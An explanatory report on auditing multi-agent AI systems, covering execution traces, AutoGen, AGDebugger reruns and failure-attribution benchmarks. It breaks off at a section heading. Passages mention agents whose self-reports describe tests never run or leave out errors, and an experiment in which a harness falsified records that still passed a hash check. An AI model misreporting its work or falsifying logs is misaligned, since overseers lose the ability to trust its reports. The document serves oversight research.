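# Can users audit the reasoning of multi-agent conversational systems?

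## What a multi-agent system records and what an audit asks of it

In a multi-agent conversational system, several AI agents, and sometimes the user, carry out a task by sending one another messages. Such systems write software, query databases, send emails and make payments. The messages are mostly in ordinary language, so a person can read them, and many products display at least some of them. Auditing a run means reconstructing afterwards what the system did and, if the outcome was wrong, finding out what was responsible. Even when the messages are readable, whether an ordinary user can do this depends first on what the system records and how much of that record reaches the user.

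### How agents run

An agent is a language model that acts in steps, calling tools and using the results to decide what to do next. The model only produces text, and a surrounding program, called the harness, does everything else. The harness sends the model its instructions, the conversation so far and a list of available tools. The model responds with either plain text or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to run a command, open a page, edit a file or use another program. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again, until the model returns an answer with no tool call or the harness reaches a limit on time or steps. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a specification from an open-source project that sets common formats for recording what software does, adds that the model must plan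 and execute tasks "in a self-directed fashion", so access to tools alone is not quite enough to make an agent.

A multi-agent system consists of several such loops, each with its own instructions and tools. The agents exchange messages, so the output of one becomes part of the input of another. An orchestrator, which may be an agent or an ordinary program, assigns the work and decides which agent acts next. Some systems also keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person can see, approve, correct or take over steps while the system runs. In AutoGen, a framework for building these systems, the user can be a participant in the agents' conversation.

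In many designs, an agent receives only what another agent passes to it and may never receive the user's own words. One builder interviewed for *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026) wanted to know at every moment what information a given agent had, "because that's where some corruption could happen."

### What a run leaves behind

A run can leave the following records. What a user sees varies by product, so the last column gives only the usual case.

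| Record | Who or what writes the text | Does the user normally see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to each agent | The developer, in advance; during the run, often the orchestrator | Seldom |
| Messages between agents | The models | In some products, as a group chat or a list of steps |
| Tool calls | The model writes the request, the harness executes it | Often, as one short line per step |
| Tool results | The program that the agent called | Sometimes, in shortened form |
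| Chain of thought | The model | Depends on the provider |
| Reasoning summary | Usually a model, working from the chain of thought | Often, where the provider withholds the original |
| Self-report | The agent that answers the user | Yes |
| Times, durations, amounts of text processed | The harness | Seldom |

The chain of thought is the text a model writes for itself before it answers or acts. A reasoning summary is a shortened version that the provider shows the user instead. A self-report is an agent's account to the user of what it did. All three are model output, and a model can describe a test it never ran as easily as one it ran. A tool result is better evidence because another program produced it, though it still passes through the harness before reaching the log.

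Readers do not distinguish these origins very well. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave language models the records of coding runs and asked them to say what had gone wrong, quoting the passages they relied on. The models also had to label whether each quotation was corroborated, meaning that it rested on something other than the agent's own words. All three models mistook the agent's narration for evidence, labelling 18, 55 and 46 percentage points more of their quotations as corroborated than a mechanical check did.

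### The trace as a tree of timed steps

An execution trace is the ordered record of a run's messages, tool calls, results and any reasoning text that the harness kept. Engineers commonly store it as a tree. OpenTelemetry's *Traces* describes a format in which the tree is made of spans, each representing a piece of work. A span has a start time, an end time, its own identifier and, unless it is at the top of the tree, its parent's identifier. All spans in a run share a trace identifier, so software can reassemble the tree even when the spans come from different machines.

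The project has added naming rules for AI agents. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows the result for a coding assistant, with an "invoke_agent" span at the top and, below it, one "chat" span for each call to the model and one "execute_tool" span for each tool the agent used. With several agents, the "invoke_agent" span can carry the agent's name and a conversation identifier, which would let a reader tell which agent took each step.

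By default, this tree contains almost no text. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, software should record the name of a tool, but the arguments the agent passed to it, the result, the instructions and the messages are all "opt-in". This is reasonable because such content is bulky, often private, and may fall under rules about who can see it. A developer who opts in can put the text on the spans or, as the conventions recommend for production systems, in a separate store with its own access controls. The software may also shorten messages, and the developer may attach a routine that modifies them before they are logged. A trace is therefore of little use to an auditor who doesn't know which settings were on. The conventions may also change; according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), they had no official release as of 21 August 2026.

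### A lost word

In an invented example, a user asks a travel service for the cheapest refundable train ticket from Leeds to London on Friday morning. An orchestrator receives the request, a search agent looks up fares and a booking agent buys the ticket. If the system is set to record full content, the log might hold these entries.

| Entry | Time | Step | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00:00 | Request to the orchestrator | Cheapest refundable ticket, Leeds to London, Friday morning |
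| 2 | 09:00:04 | Orchestrator's message to the search agent | Find the cheapest ticket, Leeds to London, Friday morning |
| 3 | 09:00:06 | Search agent's tool call | Fare search: Leeds, London, Friday, before noon, lowest price first |
| 4 | 09:00:08 | Tool result | £31, non-refundable; £58, refundable; £74, refundable |
| 5 | 09:00:11 | Search agent's message to the booking agent | Buy the £31 ticket |
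| 6 | 09:00:14 | Booking agent's tool call and its result | Purchase of the £31 ticket; payment accepted, no error |
| 7 | 09:00:17 | Booking agent's self-report to the user | Success: the cheapest Friday morning ticket, £31 |

The word "refundable" appears in entry 1 but not in entry 2, so a reader has to compare the two to see where it was lost. Entry 4 shows that the omission mattered, because the cheapest fare was the wrong one. Entry 7 correctly reports that the purchase succeeded and that £31 was the lowest price, but it doesn't reveal the error. A user who reads only that message may not learn of the mistake until they ask for a refund.

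The technical status of the steps also hides it. In OpenTelemetry's format, a span has the status "Error" if the operation hit an error, and otherwise stays at the default, "Unset". Buying the wrong ticket doesn't cause an error in this sense, so the span for the purchase would stay "Unset". With the default settings, the text of all seven entries would also be missing, and a developer would see three agents and two tool calls, with their durations and no errors.

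### Four questions for an audit

Someone who wants to know what went wrong with the ticket might be asking any of four things:

1. What did the agents do?
2. Which agent caused the result?
3. What reasons did the agents state?
4. What actually caused their behaviour?

Entries 3, 4 and 6 answer the question about actions. The agents searched by price and bought a non-refundable ticket.

Naming the agent that caused the result, which researchers call failure attribution, takes more than finding the one that made the purchase. The booking agent did that, but it bought exactly what the search agent told it to buy. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a log can mislead by recording one agent's call to an outside service but omitting the agent that delegated the task. Here the whole chain casts suspicion on the orchestrator, which left out "refundable" at entry 2,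 but does not prove that the omission caused the result. The search agent had the fare conditions at entry 4 and passed none of them on, so it might have picked the £31 fare anyway. A counterfactual rerun would help to settle this. An auditor would put "refundable" back into entry 2, run the system again from there, and see whether it buys the £58 ticket. One rerun may not be enough, because language models can give different outputs for the same input.

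A reason in the orchestrator's chain of thought can seem to explain the omission without being its cause. Suppose the harness also kept the chain of thought, and it includes a statement that price matters most to this user. Suppose too that the orchestrator hands over work by filling in a developer-designed form with fields for origin, destination, date and sort order, but none for fare conditions. The word would then have been lost whatever the orchestrator had written about price. An auditor could discover this by adding the missing field and running the step again, but would be unlikely to discover it by reading the statement more closely.

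Nian and colleagues divide the work of an audit differently, into five questions: what happened, in what context, whether the action complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. They deliberately leave out the model's reasons because they audit actions that matter for some policy, not "every latent model state". This may well be enough to decide who is responsible for a bad payment, but a user who wants to know whether the system will make the same mistake again needs to know the cause.

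A single missing field can make it impossible to tell from a log whether an agent followed a rule. Suppose software checks the rule that a booking agent may buy only a fare that meets the user's conditions. The check needs both the user's conditions and the conditions of the fare. If either is missing from every logged step that could have supplied it, the result is "undecidable" rather than "comply" or "violate". A log that keeps prices but drops fare conditions therefore can't be used to determine whether the agent broke the rule, however many entries it has.

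### Four tests of a record

How far someone can rely on an answer depends on whether the record behind it is complete, unaltered, readable in the time they have, and faithful to the system's reasoning. A record can have any one of these properties without the others.

A complete record holds everything relevant that happened and nothing that did not. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, produced incomplete records even though nobody had tampered with them. It accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and requested a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records had gaps for this or one similar reason, and all 19 looked orderly. Of the 365 records that the researchers compared with an independent log, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of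 those came from SWE-agent. A reader could not tell from a record alone whether it was one of the 33. Nian and colleagues describe a related problem with blocked attempts, retries and approvals. If the log has no entry for a human approval, nobody may have approved the step, or the software may not log approvals.

Whether anyone has altered the record since it was written is a narrower question, and engineers have good tools for answering it. Nian and colleagues rank the protection in four levels: none; a log that accepts new entries but no deletions; a hash chain, in which each entry carries a fingerprint that depends on the entries before it, so that a later change breaks the chain; and digital signatures that a third party can verify. These tools protect what the harness wrote but don't ensure that it was true. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a coding harness called aider, then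 made it write false records as it ran, leaving out the model's reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in 14 others. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs. None of the sixteen agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

The researchers did detect alterations when they kept their own ledger of the traffic between harness and model, outside the harness, and compared it with the record. In a set of runs with every rule fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The model provider had stored its own copy of every call, and that copy matched the ledger exactly, so in principle a provider could keep the separate record. An end user can seldom arrange for one. The runs also involved only coding tasks, and the result may not carry over unchanged to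 a system whose agents belong to several companies.

An audit also depends on the person reading the record. A reader can get through seven entries in a minute, but most runs worth auditing are longer. In the same experiments, human readers identified the fault in 11 of 14 tasks by majority vote. They were much worse at noticing doctored records, flagging 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones. More detail does not always help. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which developers found raw logs too wordy to help them diagnose problems. The paper's own system redraws a finished run as a diagram of connected steps. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed runs that contained errors, and they understood the runs better and found more of the errors with the diagram than with the prompt alone. Checking succeeded mainly when they compared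 several kinds of evidence, as a reader of the ticket log must compare entry 1 with entry 2.

Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what caused the model's output. The other tests do not measure it. The orchestrator's sentence about price could be recorded word for word in a complete, signed and short log and still have had nothing to do with the missing box on the form. Researchers therefore measure faithfulness by experiment, for instance by changing the model's input and checking whether the stated reasons change along with its behaviour.

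### Who gets to see what

End users, developers and outside auditors see different records. Naik and colleagues interviewed thirteen people who had built multi-agent systems and used them in their own work. They tended to want detailed logs for developers, plainer summaries for users, and audit trails where a company must show that it followed the rules. One thought it "too early" to offer users much transparency, while another wanted step-by-step traces for both developers and users. All thirteen worked for one large technology company and were builders speaking on behalf of users, so their views are better evidence of how designers think than of what users need. Naik and colleagues also note that these interests can conflict, since a summary simple enough for a user may leave out what a compliance audit requires.

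In the ticket example, the user sees entries 1 and 7, perhaps with a list of steps between them. The developer sees all seven if content recording was switched on beforehand. But the user knows the original request first-hand and can look at the ticket, which was issued by the railway and not written by any agent. That is enough to discover that something went wrong, but not to find out where.

An outside auditor, such as a regulator or a researcher, mostly depends on what the operator hands over. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for much more than current practice provides. It says developers should log inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, including the plans an agent rejected, and should build interfaces through which end users can inspect what an agent did for them. It also says that whoever operates the orchestration layer should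 keep the trail coherent across agents and organisations. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety-related entries, and found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of the agents.

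## AutoGen: the user as a participant in the agents' conversation

A user who takes part in a run depends less on what the operator shares afterwards. AutoGen, an open-source framework from Microsoft Research and three universities, gave developers an early and simple way to arrange this. Wu, Bansal and colleagues (2023) proposed in *AutoGen* that developers build applications by defining a set of agents and the rules for how they reply to one another, an approach they called conversation programming. The conversation directs the application, as a fixed sequence of commands does in an ordinary program, because each message affects which agent acts next and what information it has. A person can join in because the framework accepts a person's typed replies in the same place as a model's.

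### How the agents converse

AutoGen is built from conversable agents, which send and receive messages and keep them as context. An agent's replies can come from a language model, a tool, a person or a mix of these. AutoGen includes two common versions. The assistant agent replies with a language model. The user proxy agent acts on the user's behalf, either by asking the person for a reply or by running code that the assistant wrote and sending back the result.

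When an agent receives a message, it automatically replies to the sender unless the message meets a stopping condition. Two agents can therefore work together without an orchestrator. Developers control the exchange partly in code, for instance by limiting the number of automatic replies, and partly in English. The assistant's standard instructions are to fix its code after an error and to write "TERMINATE" when it has finished the task. Some of the program's logic therefore consists of instructions that a language model may not follow.

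For larger groups, AutoGen provides a group chat with a manager as the orchestrator. The manager picks a speaker, collects that agent's message, broadcasts it to the others and repeats the process. According to the documentation of AG2, a later offshoot of AutoGen, a language model picks the speaker under the "auto" setting. Microsoft's reference page for group chats also lists rotation, random choice and manual choice, and a developer can write a rule instead.

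### One guessing game under three settings

Each agent has a setting that determines when it asks a person for a reply. AutoGen's tutorial explains the three possible values with a game in which one agent has the number 53 in its instructions and another player tries to guess it.

| Input mode | When the agent asks the person | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| NEVER | At no point | Nothing during the run |
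| TERMINATE (the default) | When the run reaches a stopping condition | Reply and keep the run going, skip and let the agent reply automatically, or end the run |
| ALWAYS | Whenever it is the agent's turn to reply | The same |

Under NEVER, two language models play each other. The guesser tries 50, 75, 63, 57, 54, 52 and 53, and the run stops when "53" appears in its message. The tutorial congratulates the agent on its binary search, a method that halves the remaining range with each guess. The guesses fit that method, but no message mentions it, so the tutorial's description is an inference from what the agent did.

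Under the ALWAYS setting, a person takes over the guessing through an agent with no language model. The person tries 10, 79 and 76, then types "I give up", and the other agent reveals the number. Because there are only two players, the person sees every message and knows which ones they wrote.

The TERMINATE game is harder to follow. The agent that holds the number may give one automatic reply before it has to ask the person, so the model and the person take turns answering. The model answers that 50 is too low, the person answers that 75 is "too high my friend", and so on until the guesser reaches 53. The transcript puts all six answers under the same name, `agent_with_number`, and a reader can tell them apart only by a notice printed above each automatic reply. Someone who had saved the messages without the notices would have to guess from the chattier wording that a person wrote half of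 them. AG2's copy of the tutorial lists the three human answers, but it gives one guess as 74 where the transcript has 75. This ambiguity is harmless in a game, but in a system that buys train tickets, it would be unclear whether a person or a model had approved the purchase.

The setting also applies to one agent at a time. According to the tutorial, the human component comes before that agent's automatic replies and can intercept incoming messages. The person therefore receives the messages that reach that agent, but being a participant doesn't by itself let them see a separate conversation between other agents.

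### What the transcript leaves out

The transcripts of these games contain each message's text, sender, recipient and place in the order, so a reader can reconstruct what the agents told each other. Much of what shaped the messages is not in the transcripts.

The agents' instructions, often called system prompts, are in the code. In the NEVER game, the number 53 first appears in the last message, so someone with only the transcript couldn't check the "too high" and "too low" answers during the game. In the ticket example, an agent's instructions might contain a preference for low prices that no message mentions.

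A group chat also involves a hidden decision before each message about which agent speaks next. Under the "auto" setting, the manager makes this decision through a separate short conversation between two agents, nested inside the main one. If the model names several agents, or none, the manager prompts it again, by default up to two more times. Another setting controls whether these exchanges appear in the output. A run can fail because the manager never calls on the agent that would have caught a mistake, and the manager's error would not appear in any message in the main conversation.

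A developer can also use nested chats to have an agent consult other agents before it replies. Wu and colleagues describe a supply-chain assistant in which the user asks an agent called the Commander what would happen if a supplier stopped shipping to a certain roastery. The Commander gets code from a Writer, has a Safeguard check it for safety, runs it, and asks the Writer to interpret the result. The user then receives a one-sentence answer, for instance that the total cost would rise by 10.5%. Unless the developer displays the Commander's conversations with the Writer and the Safeguard, the user won't see whether the Safeguard raised an alarm and the Writer had to try again.

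A transcript can also contain text that an agent never received. Models and their providers limit how much text a request can include. Microsoft's *Intro to Transform Messages* gives an example in which a request came to 1,252,546 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, against a limit of 60,000 per minute. It suggests using filters to shorten the history before it reaches the model. One filter keeps only the most recent messages, ten in the example. According to AG2's documentation, this filter produces a new, shorter list and by default can drop the first message. Another filter described there works backwards from the newest message and discards whatever no longer fits.

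The first message usually contains the user's request. A user could therefore scroll up, find the word "refundable" and conclude that the agent had ignored it, when the word had dropped out of the agent's context several messages earlier. These two problems need different remedies, and the user can't tell from the transcript alone which one occurred.

Finally, even a complete record of the agents' messages would not explain why the model wrote them. In AutoGen's *Responsible AI FAQs*, Microsoft lists as a limitation of the framework that language models can act as "black boxes" whose rationale for a particular output is hard to understand.

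### Accountability and AutoGen's successors

Wu and colleagues wrote in their ethics statement that users should be able to follow how the agents reach decisions. They called for clear accountability and transparency mechanisms, but the statement doesn't specify any. Their experiments mostly measured other things, such as how often the agents solved a task, how much code a developer had to write and how much user time the system saved. A user can trace messages in AutoGen if the developer displays them, but to trace a decision, the user also needs the instructions, the choice of speaker and the text each model received.

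Microsoft's FAQs add that a person should always decide how to use a model's output. The NEVER mode allows this, since a person can review the result after the agents finish. But a person who wasn't asked for input during the run has to rely entirely on the record of the run.

By late 2026, Microsoft was directing new projects away from AutoGen. In October 2025 it introduced Microsoft Agent Framework, which combines AutoGen with Semantic Kernel, another of its toolkits. VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern* quotes the company as saying that both older products would stay in "maintenance mode", with fixes but no investment in new features. AutoGen's introductory page now describes the project as community-managed.

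Microsoft (2026) released version 1.0 of the new framework on 3 April. It supports group chats, human approvals, and checkpoints that let a long run resume after an interruption. The release also included a preview of DevUI, a debugger that displays messages, tool calls and orchestration decisions as they happen. DevUI could show some of what an AutoGen transcript omits, including how the orchestrator chose among agents. But it runs on the developer's machine, so the user of a finished product would still depend on what the developer chose to display.

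AutoGen's original design also survives in AG2, a separate version. According to *What Is AutoGen*, a page from the software vendor Atlan, AG2 dates from November 2024 and is administered by Chi Wang and Qingyun Wu, two of the paper's authors. AG2's *Human in the Loop* still describes the three input modes. Atlan also counted 61,042 stars for AutoGen on GitHub, a code-sharing site, on 18 September 2026, against 13,574 for Microsoft's new framework. Stars accumulate over the years, so AutoGen's higher count probably reflects its past popularity more than its current use.

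### AGDebugger: changing a message and running it again

Even a complete transcript takes a long time to read. For *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) interviewed five Microsoft developers who had built systems with AutoGen. One task could produce 50 to 100 or more wordy messages, which the developers saved as a text file and read afterwards. To test a fix, they had to restart the run and wait for it to reach the point where it had gone wrong, and the error might not recur.

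The researchers then built AGDebugger, a tool for browsing the messages, pausing a run and stepping through it one message at a time. Users can also go back to a suspect message, edit it and let the agents continue from there. AGDebugger saves each agent's state before every message and restores it on a reset, because deleting the later messages alone would leave a web-browsing agent on whatever page it had reached. The edited run becomes a new branch, and an overview shows both runs as columns with one block per message.

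AGDebugger can't fully restore the state. For the agent that browses the web, it saves the page's address and the position on the page, but not everything the page was doing. It also can't undo actions in the outside world, such as sending an email. In the ticket example, each rerun from entry 2 might buy another ticket unless the auditor first replaced the real payment service with a dummy.

Epperson and colleagues tested the tool with two questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. One asked how many at-bats the New York Yankees player with the most walks had in the 1977 baseball season (the correct answer is 519). The other asked which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east (Braintree and Honolulu). Magentic-One, a ready-made team of five agents, had consistently answered both incorrectly. Its run on the baseball question produced 71 messages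 (roughly 6,400 words), and its run on the cities question produced 90 (roughly 7,200 words).

In the first part of the study, six people looked for the errors. All worked or studied in computing, had experience with language models and came from Microsoft. Each had 15 minutes per failed run, and examined one with AGDebugger and the other with a reduced version that lacked resets and the overview. They received both the correct answer and the wrong one. For the baseball question, the participants found that the web-browsing agent had misread a table, that the orchestrator's instructions to it were too vague, and that the agents tended to fall back on a famous player from the team.

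Five of the six participants preferred the full version, mainly because they could edit messages. But the researchers judged the error descriptions equally good with both versions, so the study provides no evidence that the extra features helped people find errors. With six people, a modest benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. On average, participants read for about 10 of the 15 minutes before they tried an edit.

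The second part tested whether people could put a run right. Eight new participants, research scientists and graduate students from the same company, each took one of the two questions. They received a list of the errors from the first part and had 30 minutes to get the agents to the correct answer. They made 24 edits between them:

| Kind of edit | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Make an instruction more specific | 14 | Tell the web-browsing agent to sort the table by walks and report the at-bats in the top row |
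| Simplify an instruction | 5 | Ask only which player had the most walks, and leave the at-bats for later |
| Change the plan | 5 | Suggest looking for a Python library with baseball statistics |

Two of the eight participants reached the correct answer, both after editing messages near the start of the conversation. One changed the plan so that the agents used code instead of searching the web, and the other simplified the work on a web page by having the agents sort a table first. Participants still rated the reset feature 4.9 out of 5 on average, and many said that it helped them understand how the agents worked. The tool also let them change an agent's instructions or model, but nobody did, apparently for fear of breaking something.

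These participants knew the correct answer, had a list of the errors and understood language models far better than most users do. Their low success rate suggests that an ordinary user with the same tool and half an hour would struggle. The other six may still have diagnosed the fault correctly, since a correct diagnosis doesn't always suggest an edit that works.

### What a rerun can establish

An auditor can see from a transcript which message came before a failure, but not whether the failure depended on it. In the baseball run, the orchestrator gave a vague instruction and the web-browsing agent then misread a table. The agent might have read the table correctly with a clearer instruction, or it might have misread it anyway. Both explanations fit the same 71 messages. An auditor can test them by making the instruction more specific, rerunning from that point, and checking whether the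 agent still misreads the table.

In a counterfactual rerun like this one, everything before the edited message stays the same, so any systematic difference in the outcome must come from the edit. The method doesn't require access to the model's reasoning or rely on any agent's explanation of its own behavior.

The difficulty is the word "systematic", since two runs from the same point can end differently without any edit. Suppose the run succeeds from a given message with probability *p*₀ without the edit and *p*₁ with it. The edit changes the chance of success by *p*₁ − *p*₀, but a single rerun measures neither probability well. If *p*₀ is 30%, an edit that does nothing will still seem to work three times in ten, and an edit that raises the chance to 60% will seem to fail four times in ten.

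An auditor therefore has to repeat the edited run, and also rerun the original message unchanged to learn how often it succeeds anyway. If *p*₀ really is 30%, a useless edit would succeed five times in a row with probability 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400, so five straight successes would be strong evidence. Where the unchanged run almost never succeeds, even one success is informative. The two successes in the AGDebugger study are more persuasive because the agents had consistently failed on both questions. But Epperson and colleagues note that a user who gets a different outcome can't immediately tell a reliable fix from a lucky one, and they leave it to future tools to better support repeated comparisons.

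A message may have mattered even when editing it changes nothing, because the model receives the whole conversation so far and earlier messages can outweigh a late correction. After several failed attempts, one participant resorted to capital letters, writing "DO NOT GIVE ME A SUMMARY OF THE WHOLE PAGE". Others asked the web-browsing agent to visit three websites before responding, which seemed reasonable but could not work because that agent carries out only one action per instruction. Their failed edits therefore gave little evidence about whether the original instruction had caused the error.

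A successful edit also needs careful interpretation, because it can fix the result without identifying the cause of the failure. The participant who switched the agents to code got around the web page, but this doesn't establish that searching the web was the mistake, since the agents might also have succeeded there with a better instruction. Similarly, if an auditor of the ticket purchase changed entry 5 to "Buy the £58 ticket", the booking agent would probably buy the right one, but that would show only that it follows instructions. Restoring the missing word in entry 2 is a better test of whether the orchestrator's omission caused the error, because the search agent could still choose the wrong fare.

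Reruns also require control of the system. With AGDebugger, developers have to write the code that saves and restores each agent's state. Someone using a finished product can usually rephrase their question and ask it again, but that changes the start of the run, and everything after it may change too.

### Thirteen builders on transparency

Whether users will get tools like these depends partly on what developers think transparency is for. Naik and colleagues interviewed thirteen builders, eight in technical roles and five in roles such as design and product management, and found that they disagreed on what "transparency" meant.

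One wanted open code and everything else an outsider would need to reproduce the results. Another wanted users to be told clearly what a product can't do, so that they don't expect too much of it. A third thought of transparency as a way to check the output, with automatic measures of bias and factual accuracy. Several meant something closer to an audit but disagreed about its form. One expected to scroll through a group chat if the agents worked by group chat, and to see a diagram if they followed a business process. Another objected that "not everything is conversational", and that the interface doesn't have to be a chat just because the agents talk to each other.

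The builders preferred detailed logs for developers, who need to isolate bugs, and plainer summaries for users, mostly to help users trust the system. They proposed explaining the system's purpose, strengths and weaknesses, or demonstrating that it works. One had tried showing users the model's estimate of its own confidence in each reply, which is another self-report. These measures can help someone decide whether to use a system, but they do little to help a person who already has the wrong ticket find out how it happened. Some builders wanted users to have more. One pointed out that agents "talk a lot" and wanted a way to jump to the relevant part of the conversation.

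Another participant listed what developers ask when something goes wrong: what information the agents fetched and why, how they picked a tool and why, and how they interacted. The participant expected to find the answers in an audit log. A good log does contain what the agents fetched and which tool they used, but it may contain only the agents' stated reasons for those choices.

The "catch-22" in the study's title comes from a participant who considered transparency essential to trust. Businesses will not rely on a multi-agent system in the long run unless they can see what it is doing. But before they adopt one, they mainly want proof that it works, so developers have little reason to build in transparency when it would be easiest. Demand for it comes later, once people depend on the system. Another builder said that "usually people don't care until it is relevant for them".

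Naik and colleagues use the term "reactive" for transparency that developers add after a failure, and suggest combining it with basic measures from the start. Timing is especially important for logs, because a run can't be recorded after it has finished. If the travel service starts saving its agents' messages after the first complaint about a non-refundable ticket, its developers can investigate the next such purchase, but the customer who complained may never find out what went wrong.

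## Finding which agent caused a failure

Even when a developer has kept the full log of a failed run, someone has to find the mistake in it. Since 2025, researchers have tested how well language models do this. They collect logs of failed runs, decide which agent went wrong in each one and at which step, and ask a model to read the log and identify both. The models read the same text a person would, so their scores roughly indicate how much anyone can learn from a log without rerunning the system.

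### Who&When and its two scores

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defined this task and introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm had assembled the agents for 126 of the runs, and the other 58 came from Magentic-One, the hand-built team that failed the baseball question. The logs average 8.7 steps for the algorithm-built teams and 51.6 for Magentic-One, according to *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026).

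The correct answer for each run is its decisive error, the earliest mistaken action for which correcting it alone would have made the run succeed. Three annotators spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours finding these errors, or about 27 minutes of work per run. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and disagreed on some of these before settling on an answer. A perfect score would therefore mean matching the annotators' best judgments, including some they were unsure of.

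Zhang and colleagues score identifying the agent separately from identifying the step. Identifying the agent is easier because an agent usually acts several times in a run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a model can pick the wrong message and still get credit for naming the agent that wrote it.

In 2025, the best method for identifying the agent at fault scored 53.5%, and a different method was best at identifying the step, with 14.2%. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) saw the same split in *DeFA* when they reran the 2025 methods with newer models. When GLM-5.2 received the whole log, it named the right agent in 62.5% of runs and the right step in 17.9%. When it read one step at a time, it named the right step more often (27.2%) but the right agent less often (46.7%). Presumably the whole log helps a model judge which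 agent performed badly overall, while reading in order makes it examine each step.

### The best results of 2026

Deng and colleagues' own method, also called DeFA, correctly identified the agent responsible for the failure in 72.3% of the Who&When runs and the responsible step in 52.7%. It uses a language model to trace which earlier steps each later step took information from, pick out steps that look wrong, and follow their effects to the final answer. For each of these steps, the model then assesses whether a correct action was possible at that point and would have prevented the failure.

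In one run, the agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. A web-browsing agent retrieved a table at step 12, an assistant compared the rankings at step 16, and step 19 gave the answer as five, but the correct answer was six. The table put *Demon Slayer* tenth in the domestic ranking, but the assistant included *Wonder Woman 1984*, the next film down, instead. Comparing steps 12 and 16 shows that the assistant made the error at step 16 and that step 19 only repeated it.

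CoLFA, which appeared a month after DeFA, may exceed DeFA's 52.7%. It starts from the final answer and works backwards through handoffs and repeated details such as numbers, so the model reads only the connected steps closely. Across two benchmarks and two models, it beat the best of ten earlier methods by 1.84 to 3.26 percentage points and used 66% to 90% fewer tokens, but DeFA was not among the ten. Luo and colleagues gave the model the correct answer to each Who&When task, which a user with a doubtful result normally doesn't have.

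Better models account for only part of the progress. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the 2025 methods with GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model from July 2026. When the model read the log one step at a time, it found the decisive step in 32% of the runs by algorithm-built teams and 19% of the Magentic-One runs. The paper's own method uses labelled failures to learn which patterns in a language model's internal activity mark the decisive step as the model processes the log. It found that step in 45.4% of the runs by algorithm-built teams and 33.3% of the Magentic-One runs.

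*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still found much lower step accuracy than agent accuracy for every method it compared.

Some researchers also count near misses, since a person who knows roughly where to look can read the surrounding steps. The newer methods have much less of an advantage by this measure. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro was given the whole log, it named a step within three of the right one in 72.8% of runs, compared with 69.0% for DeFA. But most Who&When logs have about nine steps, and a range of three steps either side can cover seven of them, so a near miss there saves a reader very little reading.

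Scores above 90% come from an easier kind of test. In Who&When Pro, a 2026 benchmark, researchers put an error into a run on purpose, so they know where it is. The same methods do far worse on natural failures, which agents produced without such interference:

| Method | Right step, injected errors | Right step, natural failures |
|---|---|---|
| DeFA | 80.3% | 52.7% (Who&When) |
| ReCast | 91.4% | 45.4% and 33.3% (Who&When); 35.7% and 27.0% (TraceElephant) |
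| RecordRoute | 90.9% | 27.1% (TraceElephant) |

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduces TraceElephant, a benchmark of 218 natural failures from three agent systems. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of the same name that counts words and short strings of letters in each log entry and learns which ones tend to appear with the decisive error. The method doesn't use a language model.

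Run length explains some of the difference. Who&When Pro runs have about 6 entries each, while TraceElephant runs have about 27. Jin and colleagues found that random guessing picks the right step in 26% of the Who&When Pro runs they tested. But RecordRoute relies on word counts, which can't show whether a claim is true, so its success suggests that many injected errors also have telltale wording. A company choosing an attribution tool should therefore ask for its score on natural failures.

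A method can also find the step that caused a failure without correctly identifying the error. On 300 runs from Who&When Pro, DeFA found the right step in 80.3% but identified the right kind of error in 41.0%.

### Longer logs

LongRCA, another 2026 benchmark, has 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. CoLFA again had the best step accuracy, but its lead over the best earlier method may be tiny. The 95% confidence interval for that lead is 0.44 to 5.53 points with one model and 0.28 to 3.51 with another.

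A long log usually contains several errors. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande et al., 2025), annotators marked every error they found in 148 traces, for a total of 841, or nearly six per trace. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only 11% at locating and classifying them, though later models have probably done better. Finding an error in a trace with six isn't hard, and most of the work is deciding which one caused the failure.

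*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) narrows the search by checking the run against explicit constraints. It gives the violations to a language model, which chooses the critical step. When Deng and colleagues tested AgentRx on Who&When, it found the right step in 36% to 40% of runs, depending on the model. The same models found it in 15% to 18% of runs when given the whole log instead.

This approach works only if someone has stated the right constraints. In the ticket example, a rule that the booking agent may buy only fares that meet the user's conditions would flag the purchase at entry 6 but not the orchestrator's message at entry 2. Flagging that message would take another rule, one requiring the orchestrator to pass on every condition.

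### When two agents could have prevented the failure

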